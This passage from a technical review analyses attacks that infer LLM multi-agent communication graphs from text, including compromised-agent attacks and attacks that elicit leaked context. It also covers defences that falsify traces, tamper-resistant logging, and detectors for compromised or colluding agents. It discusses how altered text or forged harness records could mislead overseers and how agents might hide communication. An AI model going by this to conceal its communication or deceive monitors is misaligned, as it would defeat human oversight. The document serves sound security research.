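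The peak of 0.99 is weak evidence. It comes from ARG-Designer's GSM8K teams, which averaged 3.07 agents and 3.14 edges, so nearly all of them must have been groups of three with every forward edge present. If every team had three or four agents, the 100 teams contained about 321 forward pairs, and only about seven of those were not edges. An AUC computed on forward pairs would have only those seven as negative examples. If the AUC also counted backward pairs as absent edges, the order of the outputs alone would give about 0.99. Once the order is known, there is almost nothing left to infer about these graphs or the similar ones for SVAMP, yet Wu and colleagues conclude from them that simpler graphs are easier to steal.

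### A rule that uses only the order

This problem affects more than the peak. CIA's first stage recovers the agents' outputs in order, so a fair test of the second stage would compare it with the rule that uses no text and predicts that every earlier agent sends its output to every later one. That rule had an F1 of 0.8 on the planner's team.

Wu and colleagues did not test such a rule. Its scores in the table below are an original calculation from the average numbers of agents and edges in their paper. With E real edges among F forward pairs, the rule finds every edge and has a precision of E/F, so

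F1 = 2E / (E + F)

For G-Designer's GSM8K teams, this is 2 × 8.19 / (8.19 + 10), or 0.90.

| Teams | Agents | Edges / forward pairs | Order-only F1 | Order-only F1, some outputs missing | CIA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Designer, MMLU | 7 | 8.99 / 21 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| G-Designer, GSM8K | 5 | 8.19 / 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| G-Designer, SVAMP | 5 | 8.15 / 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| G-Designer, HumanEval | 6 | 11.38 / 15 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
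| AGP, MMLU | 6 | 10.87 / 15 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AGP, GSM8K | 5 | 8.45 / 10 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| AGP, SVAMP | 5 | 8.41 / 10 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| AGP, HumanEval | 6 | 11.54 / 15 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| ARG-Designer, MMLU | 5.42 | 7.84 / 12.1 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| ARG-Designer, GSM8K | 3.07 | 3.14 / 3.21 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| ARG-Designer, SVAMP | 3.05 | 3.10 / 3.15 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
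| ARG-Designer, HumanEval | 4.24 | 5.49 / 6.96 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The rule has a higher F1 than CIA in eleven of the twelve settings, with an average of 0.87 against 0.76. The exception, G-Designer on MMLU, is the only setting where fewer than half of the forward pairs are edges.

The main order-only column gives the rule's scores if the attacker recovers every output in the right order. This favours the rule, because CIA's scores come from the outputs its query actually recovered. The next column roughly adjusts for this by treating outputs as missing independently, at the rate the paper reports for each setting, and having the rule lose every edge at a missing agent. The rule still leads in nine settings, but it ties with CIA for AGP on MMLU and is very slightly behind for ARG-Designer on MMLU.

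The calculation also assumes that the number of agents includes the decision agent, since the paper's notation and worked example both count it as the last of the n agents. If the averages left it out, G-Designer's GSM8K teams would have 15 forward pairs, and the rule's F1 would fall from 0.90 to 0.71, below CIA's. ARG-Designer's teams vary in size, and the table assumes that they vary as little as the averages allow. A wider spread would lower the rule's scores somewhat, and its MMLU score could fall below CIA's.

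F1 has the advantage here of being the same whether or not the test includes backward pairs, because neither method ever reports a backward edge. Accuracy and AUC do depend on this, and the paper says only that it scores "all possible edges". Most of its accuracy figures make sense only if they include backward pairs. On G-Designer's GSM8K teams, for example, an F1 of 0.77 implies at least three errors per team. The reported accuracy of 0.84 would mean 1.6 errors if only the ten forward pairs were scored, but 3.2 if all twenty pairs were. G-Designer on MMLU is again an exception, since CIA's figures there fit forward pairs better.

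The AUC comparison depends heavily on this choice. When all ordered pairs count, the rule's AUC ranges from 0.82 to 0.99 and is higher than CIA's in eleven settings, though only barely in one of them, but it drops to 0.5 in every setting when only forward pairs count. The ablation suggests that the AUC figures may use only forward pairs, even though most of the accuracy figures do not. On ARG-Designer's GSM8K teams, CIA without the correction for shared content had an AUC of 0.63. If backward pairs counted and that version used the order, it could hardly have scored below about 0.98.

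If so, CIA extracts information from the text that the order does not contain, and its low F1 comes largely from the cut-off. On G-Designer's GSM8K teams, its accuracy and F1 together imply that it found between five and six of the eight real edges and reported fewer than one false edge on average. The cut-off of 0.5 is too strict for graphs this dense. An attacker who knew that most forward pairs were edges could lower it, but could also use the order-only rule and skip the analysis.

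Text analysis should help more on sparse graphs. The rule matches CIA's average F1 of 0.76 when about 61% of forward pairs are edges. A five-agent chain, tree or star has only 4 edges among 10 forward pairs, so the rule's F1 is 0.57. Cheung and colleagues ran CIA on chains, trees and stars, and its F1 was above 0.87, compared with about 0.62 for GPT-5.4. This is the best evidence that the second stage of CIA adds something. However, they report a best-case version of the attack and assume that the attacker already has the agents' messages, so the result doesn't show what someone could achieve from final answers alone. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* repeats the attack on the original twelve settings, and its examples again show CIA recovering most of the edges. But these graphs are as dense as before, so the examples don't show whether the second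 stage helps.

### Larger teams, several rounds and other channels

The teams in these experiments have at most seven agents, and each agent in CIA's model writes once. Larger teams make the elicitation stage harder. If every agent copies all the records it receives, the final record contains one entry for each path through the graph to the decision agent. A chain of n agents produces n − 1 entries, while a complete graph produces 2^(n−1) − 1, which is 15 for five agents, 63 for seven and 32,767 for sixteen. Agents could delete the repeats, but they would then have to edit a long record without losing anything else. Even in MASLeak's small teams, overall extraction became less successful as the number of agents rose from three to six.

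Large teams are also likely to be sparser, since reading every other agent's work quickly takes a lot of compute as the team grows. The order-only rule would do badly on sparse teams, as its F1 of 0.22 for a chain of 16 agents shows. Whether CIA would do much better is unknown, since false positives add up quickly in large teams.

When agents talk for several rounds, the order in which they write no longer determines the direction of an edge. In a debate, each agent writes both before and after the others, so any two agents could have influenced each other. An attacker could treat each turn as a separate node, as Liu and colleagues do when they diagnose faults, but would then have to recover every turn separately from the final answer. An agent's successive turns would also resemble each other regardless of what it had read, and the correction would have to remove that similarity too.

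Neither attack has been tested on a team that changes its communication graph during a single run. CIA's estimates come from several variations of a task, so they could mix different graphs if the team rearranged itself for each variation. Cheung and colleagues say that changing graphs are also an open problem for hiding a team's structure.

Both attacks also use the messages that agents pass along designed links. A solver that reads another solver's notes in a shared folder would not necessarily list that solver as a predecessor or copy the notes into its record. CIA might detect the resulting similarity if it recovered both solvers' outputs, but the experiments would count this discovery as an error because they score CIA's guesses against the graph that the design method produced.

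## Inferring the graph from intercepted messages

An attacker who controls one agent in the team can read the messages that agent receives, so the other agents do not need to copy their work into the final answer. In WebWeaver, an attack by Xiong and colleagues, these messages do not name their senders. The attacker guesses the agent's neighbours from the text of the messages, then uses those neighbours to guess the rest of the graph.

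### Guessing the sender

WebWeaver's classifier estimates

P(sender = s | message m)

for every agent s on the team and picks the most probable one. The attacker trains it on dialogues from a team of its own, where it knows who wrote each message. The classifier looks at meaning, vocabulary and simple features of style, such as word length, punctuation and the share of digits. Each sender it names becomes a neighbour of the controlled agent.

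Xiong and colleagues tested this on common-sense questions (CSQA), the GSM8K maths problems, and the statements of fact and social stereotypes from the NetSafe experiments. The F1 score for identifying the sender was between 0.88 and 0.98. All agents in a team ran on the same small open model, so the classifier was mainly recognising roles.

The classifier may also have been recognising the graph. The appendix lists three features that do not come from the message: the round number, the receiver's identity, and whether the receiver appears to be a hub. In a star, every message to an outer agent comes from the hub, so a classifier trained on stars could identify the sender of those messages without using the text. A version built on BERT, a model that encodes text, did about as well, which suggests the text is enough, unless that version also used the extra features.

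Small error rates matter because the published pseudocode adds an edge for every sender the classifier predicts. If 88% of predictions are right, the classifier has only about an 8% chance of correctly identifying every sender for an agent that receives 20 messages. Adding an edge only after the classifier attributes several messages to the same sender would remove many of the false edges.

### Filling in the rest

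For the links it cannot see, WebWeaver uses a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. During training, the attacker takes the adjacency matrix of a known graph, x_0, and adds random noise to it in steps:

x_t = √(1 − β_t) × x_(t−1) + √β_t × noise

Here β_t sets the amount of noise at step t. After enough steps almost nothing of the graph is left. A neural network ε_θ learns to estimate the noise in x_t, and the attacker can then run the process backwards from pure noise:

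x_(t−1) = (1/√α_t) × [x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) × ε_θ(x_t, t)] + σ_t z

where α_t = 1 − β_t, ᾱ_t is the product of all the α values up to step t, and σ_t z is a little fresh noise. At the end, a cut-off turns the numbers into ones and zeros.

On its own, this process would produce a typical graph that might contradict what the attacker knows. WebWeaver prevents this with a mask M, a matrix with a 1 for every pair whose status the attacker has observed. At each step it takes the network's version of the graph, x_pred, and a copy of the observed links, A_obs, with the amount of noise the network expects at that step:

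x_obs = √ᾱ_(t−1) × A_obs + √(1 − ᾱ_(t−1)) × noise

It then combines them entry by entry:

x_(t−1) = (1 − M) ⊙ x_pred + M ⊙ x_obs

Suppose the attacker controls the checker in the planner's team and has identified both solvers as its neighbours. WebWeaver ignores the direction of edges, so the matrix is symmetric:

| | Planner | Solver 2 | Solver 3 | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0 | ? | ? | 0 |
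| Solver 2 | ? | 0 | ? | 1 |
| Solver 3 | ? | ? | 0 | 1 |
| Checker | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mask is 0 at the question marks and 1 elsewhere. One late step, with ᾱ_(t−1) = 0.96, might look like this:

| Pair | Mask | x_pred | x_obs | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, solver 2 | 0 | 0.7 | not used | 0.7 |
| Planner, solver 3 | 0 | 0.4 | not used | 0.4 |
| Solver 2, solver 3 | 0 | 0.1 | not used | 0.1 |
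| Planner, checker | 1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Solver 2, checker | 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Solver 3, checker | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If these values barely changed in the remaining steps, a cut-off of 0.5 would give a chain from the planner through solver 2 and the checker to solver 3, missing the link between the planner and solver 3. This graph would still have an F1 of 0.86. A network trained only on chains, stars, trees and complete graphs could easily make this mistake, because the true graph is a ring once direction is ignored.

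The network's only inputs are the noisy matrix and the step number. The messages therefore affect the result only through the attacker's neighbours, and everything else depends on which graphs were common in the training data. If the classifier wrongly identifies an agent as a neighbour, the mask keeps that false edge through the final step.

Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that the masked process samples correctly from the graphs that fit the known links. The proof conditions on the noisy copy of those links at each step instead of their true values, so the guarantee is probably only approximate.

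### Passive and active results

WebWeaver also has an active version that induces other agents to pass on their own context, so that the attacker can apply its classifier to messages from beyond its neighbourhood.

The scores include mean reciprocal rank (MRR). In the usual definition, each agent's score is 1 divided by the position of its highest-ranked true neighbour in the attacker's ranking, and MRR is the average of these scores. If that position is first for two agents and second for two others, MRR is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75.

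| Dataset | Passive precision | Passive recall | Passive F1 | Passive MRR | Active F1 | Active MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Facts | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stereotypes | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The active version produced no false edges on any dataset, and its recall ranged from 0.77 to 1. The passive version's F1 was nearly the same on the datasets with the least and most accurate sender guesses, so most of its errors probably come from the part of the graph that it fills in.

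Passive scores of about 0.8 are less impressive than they look if the test counts the links the attacker already knows. Take a chain of five agents in which the attacker has two neighbours. An attacker who knew only its neighbours and that the team was a chain could pick at random from the six possible chains and get three of the four edges right on average, an F1 of 0.75. In a chain of 20 agents, the same strategy would score about 0.2. Pairs that include the attacker make up 40% of all pairs in a team of five and 10% in a team of 20. Xiong and colleagues varied the team size from 5 to 20 only for the active version, whose F1 stayed high, so it is unclear how well the passive version would work in large teams.

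MRR needs a similar correction. A random ranking scores about 0.64 on a five-agent chain and 0.43 on a ten-agent chain, and every ranking scores 1 on a complete graph.

Xiong and colleagues compared WebWeaver with MASLeak and with CZRL, a general method for completing graphs. All three faced a filter that rejected requests for the identities of neighbouring agents. Across four graph shapes and four datasets, WebWeaver's F1 was 0.83 to 0.97, CZRL's was 0.15 to 0.58, and MASLeak's was at most 0.05. WebWeaver's near-perfect precision in this test suggests that its scores come mostly from the active version, although the passive version also beat both baselines.

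These baselines are weak. The filter removes the information that MASLeak tries to obtain. On complete graphs, CZRL scored 0.33 to 0.58, while linking every pair of agents without reading any messages would score 1. Some of WebWeaver's figures in this comparison also cannot be right. For complete graphs on GSM8K, the paper gives a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.96, but F1 cannot exceed both precision and recall.

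### What the attacker has to know

WebWeaver's attacker starts with a list of the team's members. The classifier must choose each message's sender from that list, so it would attribute a message from an unlisted agent to a listed one, which would add a false edge to the inferred graph.

The attacker also needs labelled dialogues from a similar team. Xiong and colleagues imagine a university that records its own agents working in one field and then infers the structure of a team working in another. Their experiments do not appear to test this transfer between fields, because they use the same collection of dialogues for both training and inference.

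The agents' roles were unusually distinct. In the test of larger teams, one agent gives a confidence score between 0 and 1, another argues against the majority view, and a third puts the final decision into a strict data format. A single line of output could identify any of them. Some roles also reveal part of the graph, such as a moderator told to summarise the arguments of agents 1 to 16. Xiong and colleagues found that the attack worked at least as well on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They attribute this to larger models keeping more strictly to their roles.

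Finally, ignoring the direction of edges discards something the attacker knows, because a message from solver 2 to the checker shows which way the information went.

### Agents that share a role or a model

Agents with the same role are still easy to tell apart if they run on models from different companies. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) gave four commercial models the same instructions for analysing political statements and removed identifying names from the prompts. A small trained classifier identified the model family with an F1 of 0.98 on statements outside its training data. It reached most of its best performance with about 440 training texts.

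An attacker may not need training data. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models could identify who wrote a text without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It rarely named the exact model, and did so for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces, which are longer and less constrained than many messages between agents.

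The task gets harder as the models get closer. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on answers to open-ended prompts:

| Candidates | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Eight models from different families | 81% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and a smaller model distilled from it | 75% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 50% |
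| One Llama model with slightly different strengths of fine-tuning | close to 50% | 50% |

An attacker can identify a sender more accurately by combining guesses from several messages. Suppose an attacker knew that 25 messages all came from the same agent, which was one of two candidates, and could identify the sender of each message with 61% accuracy. A majority vote would be right about 87% of the time, provided the errors were independent.

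The classifier's accuracy also depends on the type of work. When Modarres and colleagues tested the eight-way classifier on a new set of prompts, it was right for 85% of explanations but only 36% of rewritten texts and 39% of texts that combined given sources. Many agents in a team rewrite or combine text. A checker that merges two solutions has less room for its own style than a planner starting from nothing.

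A model's style seems to be mostly in its word choice. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) describes an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which a classifier correctly identified which of five chat systems had written a text for 97.1% of texts, and for 88.9% after the words had been shuffled. According to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), randomness in training can also cause detectable differences between models trained separately on identical data.

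If two agents run on the same copy of a model, with the same instructions and inputs, their messages come from the same probability distribution. No classifier can then tell them apart better than chance, however many messages it receives. *Position* (2025) makes the related point that agents without memory or accumulated context are hard to tell apart when they use the same underlying model.

The remaining clue is what each agent has read. *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities* (2024) placed ten agents on a grid, where each received messages only from agents nearby. The agents shared one model and started with no personality or memories, but such agents can become different because they receive different messages. The same could happen to the two solvers if only solver 3 read a certain web page and then kept mentioning it. But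 a classifier trained on another team could not have learned to look for those mentions, so the attacker would have to group messages by their content during the run.

Mistaking identical agents for each other does not always make the inferred graph wrong. The two solvers have the same neighbours, so swapping their names leaves the graph of the planner's team unchanged. The greater risk is that the attacker treats them as a single agent and leaves a whole branch out of the graph.

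Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) found in *Social Simulacra in the Wild* that individual agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, were easier to tell apart than human users of Reddit. They attribute this to agents with unusual styles that posted heavily. They did not know which models or instructions the agents had, so the result does not show how easily agents with the same setup could be told apart.

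An owner can also make identical agents distinguishable. The method in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) hides a different statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. An auditor with the keys to these signals scores every stretch of text for each agent's signal and assigns the stretch to the agent whose signal matches best. This identifies which agent wrote each part after the sender labels are lost, but does not by itself show which agents read it.

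### Reading an ordered transcript

If an attacker or overseer has all the messages in order, the simplest method is to give them to a language model and ask who read whom. Cheung and colleagues adapted a prompt from CIA that tells the model how much confidence to place in each kind of evidence for an edge from agent i to agent j:

| Evidence in agent j's text | Confidence in the prompt | What else could explain it |
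|---|---|---|
| It mentions or reviews i's work | 80–100% | Another agent quoted that work |
| It runs code or reads data that only i produced | 80–100% | Another agent forwarded the material |
| It uses a plan, term or variable name that came from i | 50–79% | Another agent passed it on, or the two share a model |
| It answers i's question or carries out i's task | 50–79% | The user's query asked for the same thing |
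| It merely seems to follow from i's text | Below 50% | Both worked from the query |

The percentages are instructions to the model. Cheung and colleagues did not measure how often each cue marks a real edge. The alternative explanations in the last column are additions to their scheme.

Most of these cues show that information got from one agent to another, but not that it went directly. If the checker uses a variable name that the planner invented, a careful reader would first look for the name in the solvers' messages and infer a direct edge only if it was missing there. This check is the verbal equivalent of conditioning on the solvers' outputs. The prompt instead asks the model to judge each pair separately.

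Matching messages by wording or reasoning can identify the wrong sender. In the room-painting run from *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, the programmer had read only the analyst's work, but its program subtracted the painted rooms, a method closer to the solver's than the analyst's. A reader who matched methods would probably infer a false edge from the solver to the programmer and miss the real one from the analyst.

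Liu and colleagues make such guesses easier to check. Their tool replaces the agents' names with neutral labels and uses a language model to sort each relation into one of five types: control, use of another's work, feedback, reading from a shared pool, or independent work. The model must cite one or two passages for each relation, and fixed rules reject the relation if the passages do not support it. This guards against edges with no basis in the text, but it cannot detect edges that left no trace in the text.

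Teams that communicate through a shared message pool are the hardest to recognise. On the 408 runs from a single framework, the tool recognised only 57% of them, compared with 89% of centralised teams and 87% of layered ones. Agents can post to a pool without addressing anyone and read from it without saying so.

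## Tests of methods that hide the graph

Every method that infers a communication graph from text relies on connected agents leaving traces in each other's work. In 2026, two research groups published defences that falsify those traces to stop rivals from copying a team's design. MIRAGE, from *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection*, changes the text that outsiders see. Illusion, by Cheung and colleagues, makes the agents send each other extra messages. Both can also be used to test how reliable a graph inferred from text is.

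### Showing outsiders a false graph

MIRAGE first picks a decoy, a false graph with the same agents in the same order. Edges in the decoy must run from earlier agents to later ones, and every agent must have a path to the decision agent. A deviation measure, which the paper calls the structural camouflage ratio, shows how far the decoy differs from the real graph:

deviation = 1 − (number of edges in both graphs) / (number of edges in either graph)

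The planner's team has the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4 and 3→4. Suppose the decoy has 1→2, 1→4, 2→3 and 3→4. The two graphs share two edges and have six distinct edges in total, so the deviation is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Identical graphs have a deviation of 0, and graphs with no edge in common have a deviation of 1. Every decoy for this team includes 3→4, because agent 3 can send its output only to agent 4, so the maximum deviation is 0.83.

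The team then does its work on the real graph, and MIRAGE prepares a separate version of the agents' text for outsiders. For each edge that exists only in the decoy, a language model writes a passage suggesting that the receiver drew on the sender's work. For each real edge that the decoy leaves out, MIRAGE paraphrases the receiver's output several times and keeps the version with the lowest value of

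(change in meaning) + λ × (remaining dependence on the hidden senders)

where λ sets the importance of hiding the edge relative to preserving the meaning. In the example, solver 3 would appear to have built on solver 2's solution, and the checker would appear to have read the plan. The plan's influence on solver 3 would be harder to see.

The next table shows how well CIA, the attack that compares agents' outputs for similarity, did on teams designed by G-Designer. The scores for undefended teams are from Wu and colleagues, and the MIRAGE experiments used the same datasets and design method.

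| Dataset | AUC, undefended | AUC with MIRAGE | F1, undefended | F1 with MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| GSM8K | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| SVAMP | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| HumanEval | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

Two simpler defences, a protective instruction and markers that set off the user's input, left CIA with an F1 between 0.56 and 0.71.

MIRAGE weakens CIA a lot, but CIA still does better than guessing. CIA's AUC with MIRAGE is slightly higher than GPT-5's on the same teams without the defense. The F1 scores also don't show whether CIA inferred the decoy graph or just made more errors. An attacker who perfectly recovered a decoy with a deviation of 0.67 and took it for the real graph would have an F1 of 0.5. In the paper's examples, CIA misses many real edges and reports some false ones.

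The defence also leaves the number and order of agents unchanged. An attacker who recovered every output in order could still apply the order-only rule and get the same F1 of about 0.90 on G-Designer's GSM8K teams. These teams use about eight of their ten forward pairs, so a decoy can add only about two false edges and must differ from the real graph mainly by leaving out real ones.

The paper reports only minor changes in task accuracy, though its main results don't include a test of how large a loss the data can rule out. Requiring a larger deviation hid the graph better but reduced task accuracy more. Since the agents still work on the real graph, this loss of accuracy presumably comes from rewriting the text that outsiders receive.

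The experiments used CIA as published, without adapting it to MIRAGE. An attacker who knew about the defence might be able to exploit it, as an original calculation for the planner's team shows. Twenty-one graphs, including the real one, satisfy the rules for decoys, and seven of them have a deviation of at least 0.6. The false edge 1→4 appears in five of the seven and 2→3 in six, whereas the real edges 1→2, 1→3 and 2→4 each appear in only two. If MIRAGE picked one of the seven at random for each query, an attacker who could recover the decoys would see the false edges more often than most of the real ones, and could use this pattern to help infer the real graph. Using the same decoy every time would prevent this, but an attacker who recovered that decoy and knew the minimum deviation could still rule out between 11 and 15 of the 21 graphs, depending on the decoy.

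### Sending extra messages

Cheung and colleagues assume that the attacker already has the messages between agents, so Illusion changes the messages themselves. It adds fake edges to the team's graph and sends fake messages along them. These messages should look genuine but have little effect.

Before the team is deployed, a language model writes templates for messages along possible extra edges, except those that would create a loop. The model is told to imitate the sender's style and format, add no new information and avoid swaying the receiver. During a run, the sender uses the template to write a message that fits the current query, its own output and what the receiver has already read.

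Cheung and colleagues looked for the least disruptive edges by inserting the fake messages into recorded runs and measuring how much each receiver's response changed. They then added edges one at a time, up to a maximum of three. After each addition, they ran the whole team on 30 questions and stopped if its behaviour changed too much.

The final check used 100 new questions. An ordinary significance test could not show that the fake messages were harmless, because a test with too little data also finds no difference. Cheung and colleagues instead used an equivalence test, which requires evidence that any difference is smaller than a fixed margin. It works as follows:

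1. The team answers each question ten times without fake messages and ten times with them, and a small language model turns each answer into a vector.
2. The test measures the similarity of every pair of original answers (45 pairs) and of every original answer with every new one (100 pairs).
3. It calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of similarities, which is zero if their distributions are identical.
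4. Small samples differ by chance, so it subtracts the average divergence that results from shuffling the 20 answers between the two groups.
5. It averages the result over all the questions. The team passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.05 and 0.05.

Cheung and colleagues tested chains, trees and stars with two small open models on three datasets, and all 18 combinations passed. They also required evidence that task accuracy fell by less than five percentage points, and 16 combinations met this condition. The exceptions were the stars on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy there fell by about two points with each model, but the data could not rule out a loss of about six.

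The equivalence test can miss changes that matter to users. In a chain of Llama agents on GSM8K, fake messages raised accuracy from 82.1% to 86.5% (95% confidence interval for the gain, 1.5 to 7.3 points), yet the estimated change in outputs was 0.009, far inside the equivalence margin. The extra communication evidently helped, even though the fake messages should have added nothing.

### How well the fake messages work

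With Illusion, CIA's F1 fell from over 0.87 to 0.62, and its graph similarity fell from over 0.94 to 0.71. GPT-5.4's F1 fell from over 0.62 to below 0.38. On five-agent teams of these shapes, the order-only rule, which ignores the text, would have done better than GPT-5.4, with an F1 of 0.57.

When an agent sends a fake message, the message adds an edge to the actual graph. Cheung and colleagues want to protect the original design, so they count finding such an edge as an error. In a five-agent chain with three fake edges added, an attack that found all seven edges would recover the actual graph perfectly, but its F1 against the original design would be only 0.73. Some of the drop in scores may therefore come from attacks correctly detecting the added communication.

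An attacker might try to remove the fake messages first. Cheung and colleagues tested two filters:

- One removes the messages least similar to the task. They told it exactly how many messages were fake, and its F1 for finding them was 0.53.
- The other asks a language model to pick out messages that look fake. Its F1 was 0.39, only slightly better than guessing.

Both filters removed many genuine messages, which made the attacks less accurate. CIA's F1 in this test was 0.63 without a filter and about 0.50 with either one, and GPT-5.4's fell from 0.35 to 0.28 or lower. Graph similarity rose after filtering, but Cheung and colleagues attribute this to the inferred graph returning to roughly the right size, since the measure ignores which agent is which.

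Illusion may be less effective against an attacker who knows how it works than against these filters. A fake message imitates its sender's earlier output and adds no new information, so the transcript should contain pairs of messages with nearly the same content. In a team where each agent normally writes once, such a pair would be suspicious. Neither filter specifically looks for these pairs, and Cheung and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attacks to future work.

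The fake messages also cost money. Adding three fake edges used about 1,000 more tokens and reduced CIA's F1 by 30%. Adding three more used about another 1,000 tokens and reduced F1 by another 16%. Cheung and colleagues recommend two or three fake edges. They also tried Illusion on MetaGPT, a software-writing team with a product manager, architect, engineer and tester. The attacks became substantially less accurate, while the share of programs that passed their tests fell only from 73.4% to 73.3%.

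The harmlessness tests did not include a faulty agent. In the planner's team, a fake edge from solver 2 to solver 3 could lead solver 3 to copy solver 2's mistake, just as their shared folder could. Extra edges could also shorten the route by which private data leaks.

### What the attacker can see

MIRAGE assumes that attackers see only final answers, in which it has already rewritten any internal text. Cheung and colleagues object that the original messages may leak without being rewritten, for example from memory or through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. The objection is strongest for leaked memory and for attackers who control an agent, as in WebWeaver, the attack by Xiong and colleagues. It is weaker for a jailbreak whose results appear in the final answer, since MIRAGE could still rewrite them.

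Illusion works against an attacker who sees more, but it can only add edges, not hide real ones. It therefore needs a sparse graph with many unused pairs. Its experiments used such graphs, while MIRAGE's used mostly dense ones. Cheung and colleagues did not compare the two defences directly because MIRAGE's code was not public, so the published scores don't show which one hides a given graph better.

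### Consequences for oversight

Text altered by either defence would probably mislead an overseer who reads only the agents' outputs, although neither defence was designed to do this and neither paper tests it. With the decoy above, someone tracing an error in solver 3's work would start with solver 2 and might overlook the plan. But MIRAGE has access to the whole graph and can rewrite every agent's text. Two agents trying to hide their communication would normally control only their own outputs, so they might hide it much less effectively.

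A record made where the system delivers messages should not have the same weakness, because rewording a message does not change its sender, receiver or delivery time. The record would show the four real edges of the planner's team however MIRAGE changed the text. With Illusion, it would also show the fake messages, and the overseer would need the original design to tell which edges were added.

The overseer also has to trust whoever writes the record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied records of coding runs by single agents. The harness, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, normally writes these records. The researchers altered one item in each of 115 records and asked three models to tell the altered records from clean ones. The model that did this best caught 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the clean ones.

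Keeping a second, independent record outside the harness worked much better. On another set of runs, Dai and colleagues automatically compared this record with the harness's own, detecting 64 of 66 alterations and flagging none of 84 clean records. They also found that one widely used harness had left tool calls out of its record in 19 of 28 runs, though no one had tampered with it. The same approach should work for messages between agents, although they did not test it on teams.

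Few systems seem to keep a record that an outsider could check without trusting the system itself. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that did. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, also found that descriptions of existing systems did not show that tampering with their records could be detected.

In *PCM*, Ghosh (2026) proposes a protocol that would make records harder to forge. A service outside the agents' control signs each message and keeps a log that agents cannot write to. If the service is honest, a receiver can use log entries to check that an event took place. The receiver cannot check that an event did not take place, because the sender chooses which entries to show. An overseer who saw only those entries could therefore confirm an edge but not rule out others.

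Even a complete message log would not show that solver 3 read solver 2's notes in their shared folder. *AgentSpy* (2026) describes a tool that records agents' file access and network traffic at the operating-system level, without relying on what the agents report. The tool could show that solver 3 opened the file, but not whether the notes affected its answer.

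## Tests of methods that detect compromised or colluding agents

An overseer may need to find an agent that an attacker has taken over, work out which agent caused a failure, or discover that several agents are secretly working together. Researchers who look for compromised agents or the causes of failures usually assume they have a log of who sent what to whom. Collusion is harder to find because the agents may use a channel that isn't logged.

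### Finding a compromised agent on a known graph

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, used the communication graph to find agents that an attacker had manipulated through their instructions, memory or tools. After each round of discussion, their detector goes through four steps:

1. A small language model turns each agent's messages so far into a vector, h_i, and the messages sent from agent j to agent i into another vector, e_ji.
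2. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using those of the agents it hears from: new h_i = COMB(h_i, AGGR over senders j of ψ(h_j, e_ji)). Here ψ combines a sender's vector with that of its messages, AGGR pools the results over all senders, and COMB merges the pool with the agent's own vector.
3. A classifier turns the final vector into a probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The system removes the outgoing edges of every flagged agent before the next round.

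Suppose an attacker controls solver 2 in the planner's team. The detector can consider how solver 2's answer relates to the plan it received. If the detector flags solver 2, the edge from solver 2 to the checker disappears and the checker relies on solver 3. A false alarm has the same effect, and the checker loses a second solution that might have exposed a mistake.

Wang and colleagues trained the detector on teams of eight agents and then applied it unchanged to larger teams. The table shows the share of agents that behaved wrongly or maliciously after three rounds.

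| Agents | Without G-Safeguard | With G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.9% | 0% |
| 35 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| 50 | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| 65 | 50.8% | 11.5% |
| 80 | 22.8% | 2.2% |

The detector also worked on other models and graph shapes, though unevenly. When DeepSeek-V3 agents arranged in stars answered common-sense questions, 74% were wrong after three rounds without the detector and 29% with it, close to the 25% that were wrong before they communicated. But when the attack came through tools, Claude 3.5 Haiku agents did worse with the detector in all four graph shapes. In chains, for example, 29% misbehaved with it and 21% without it.

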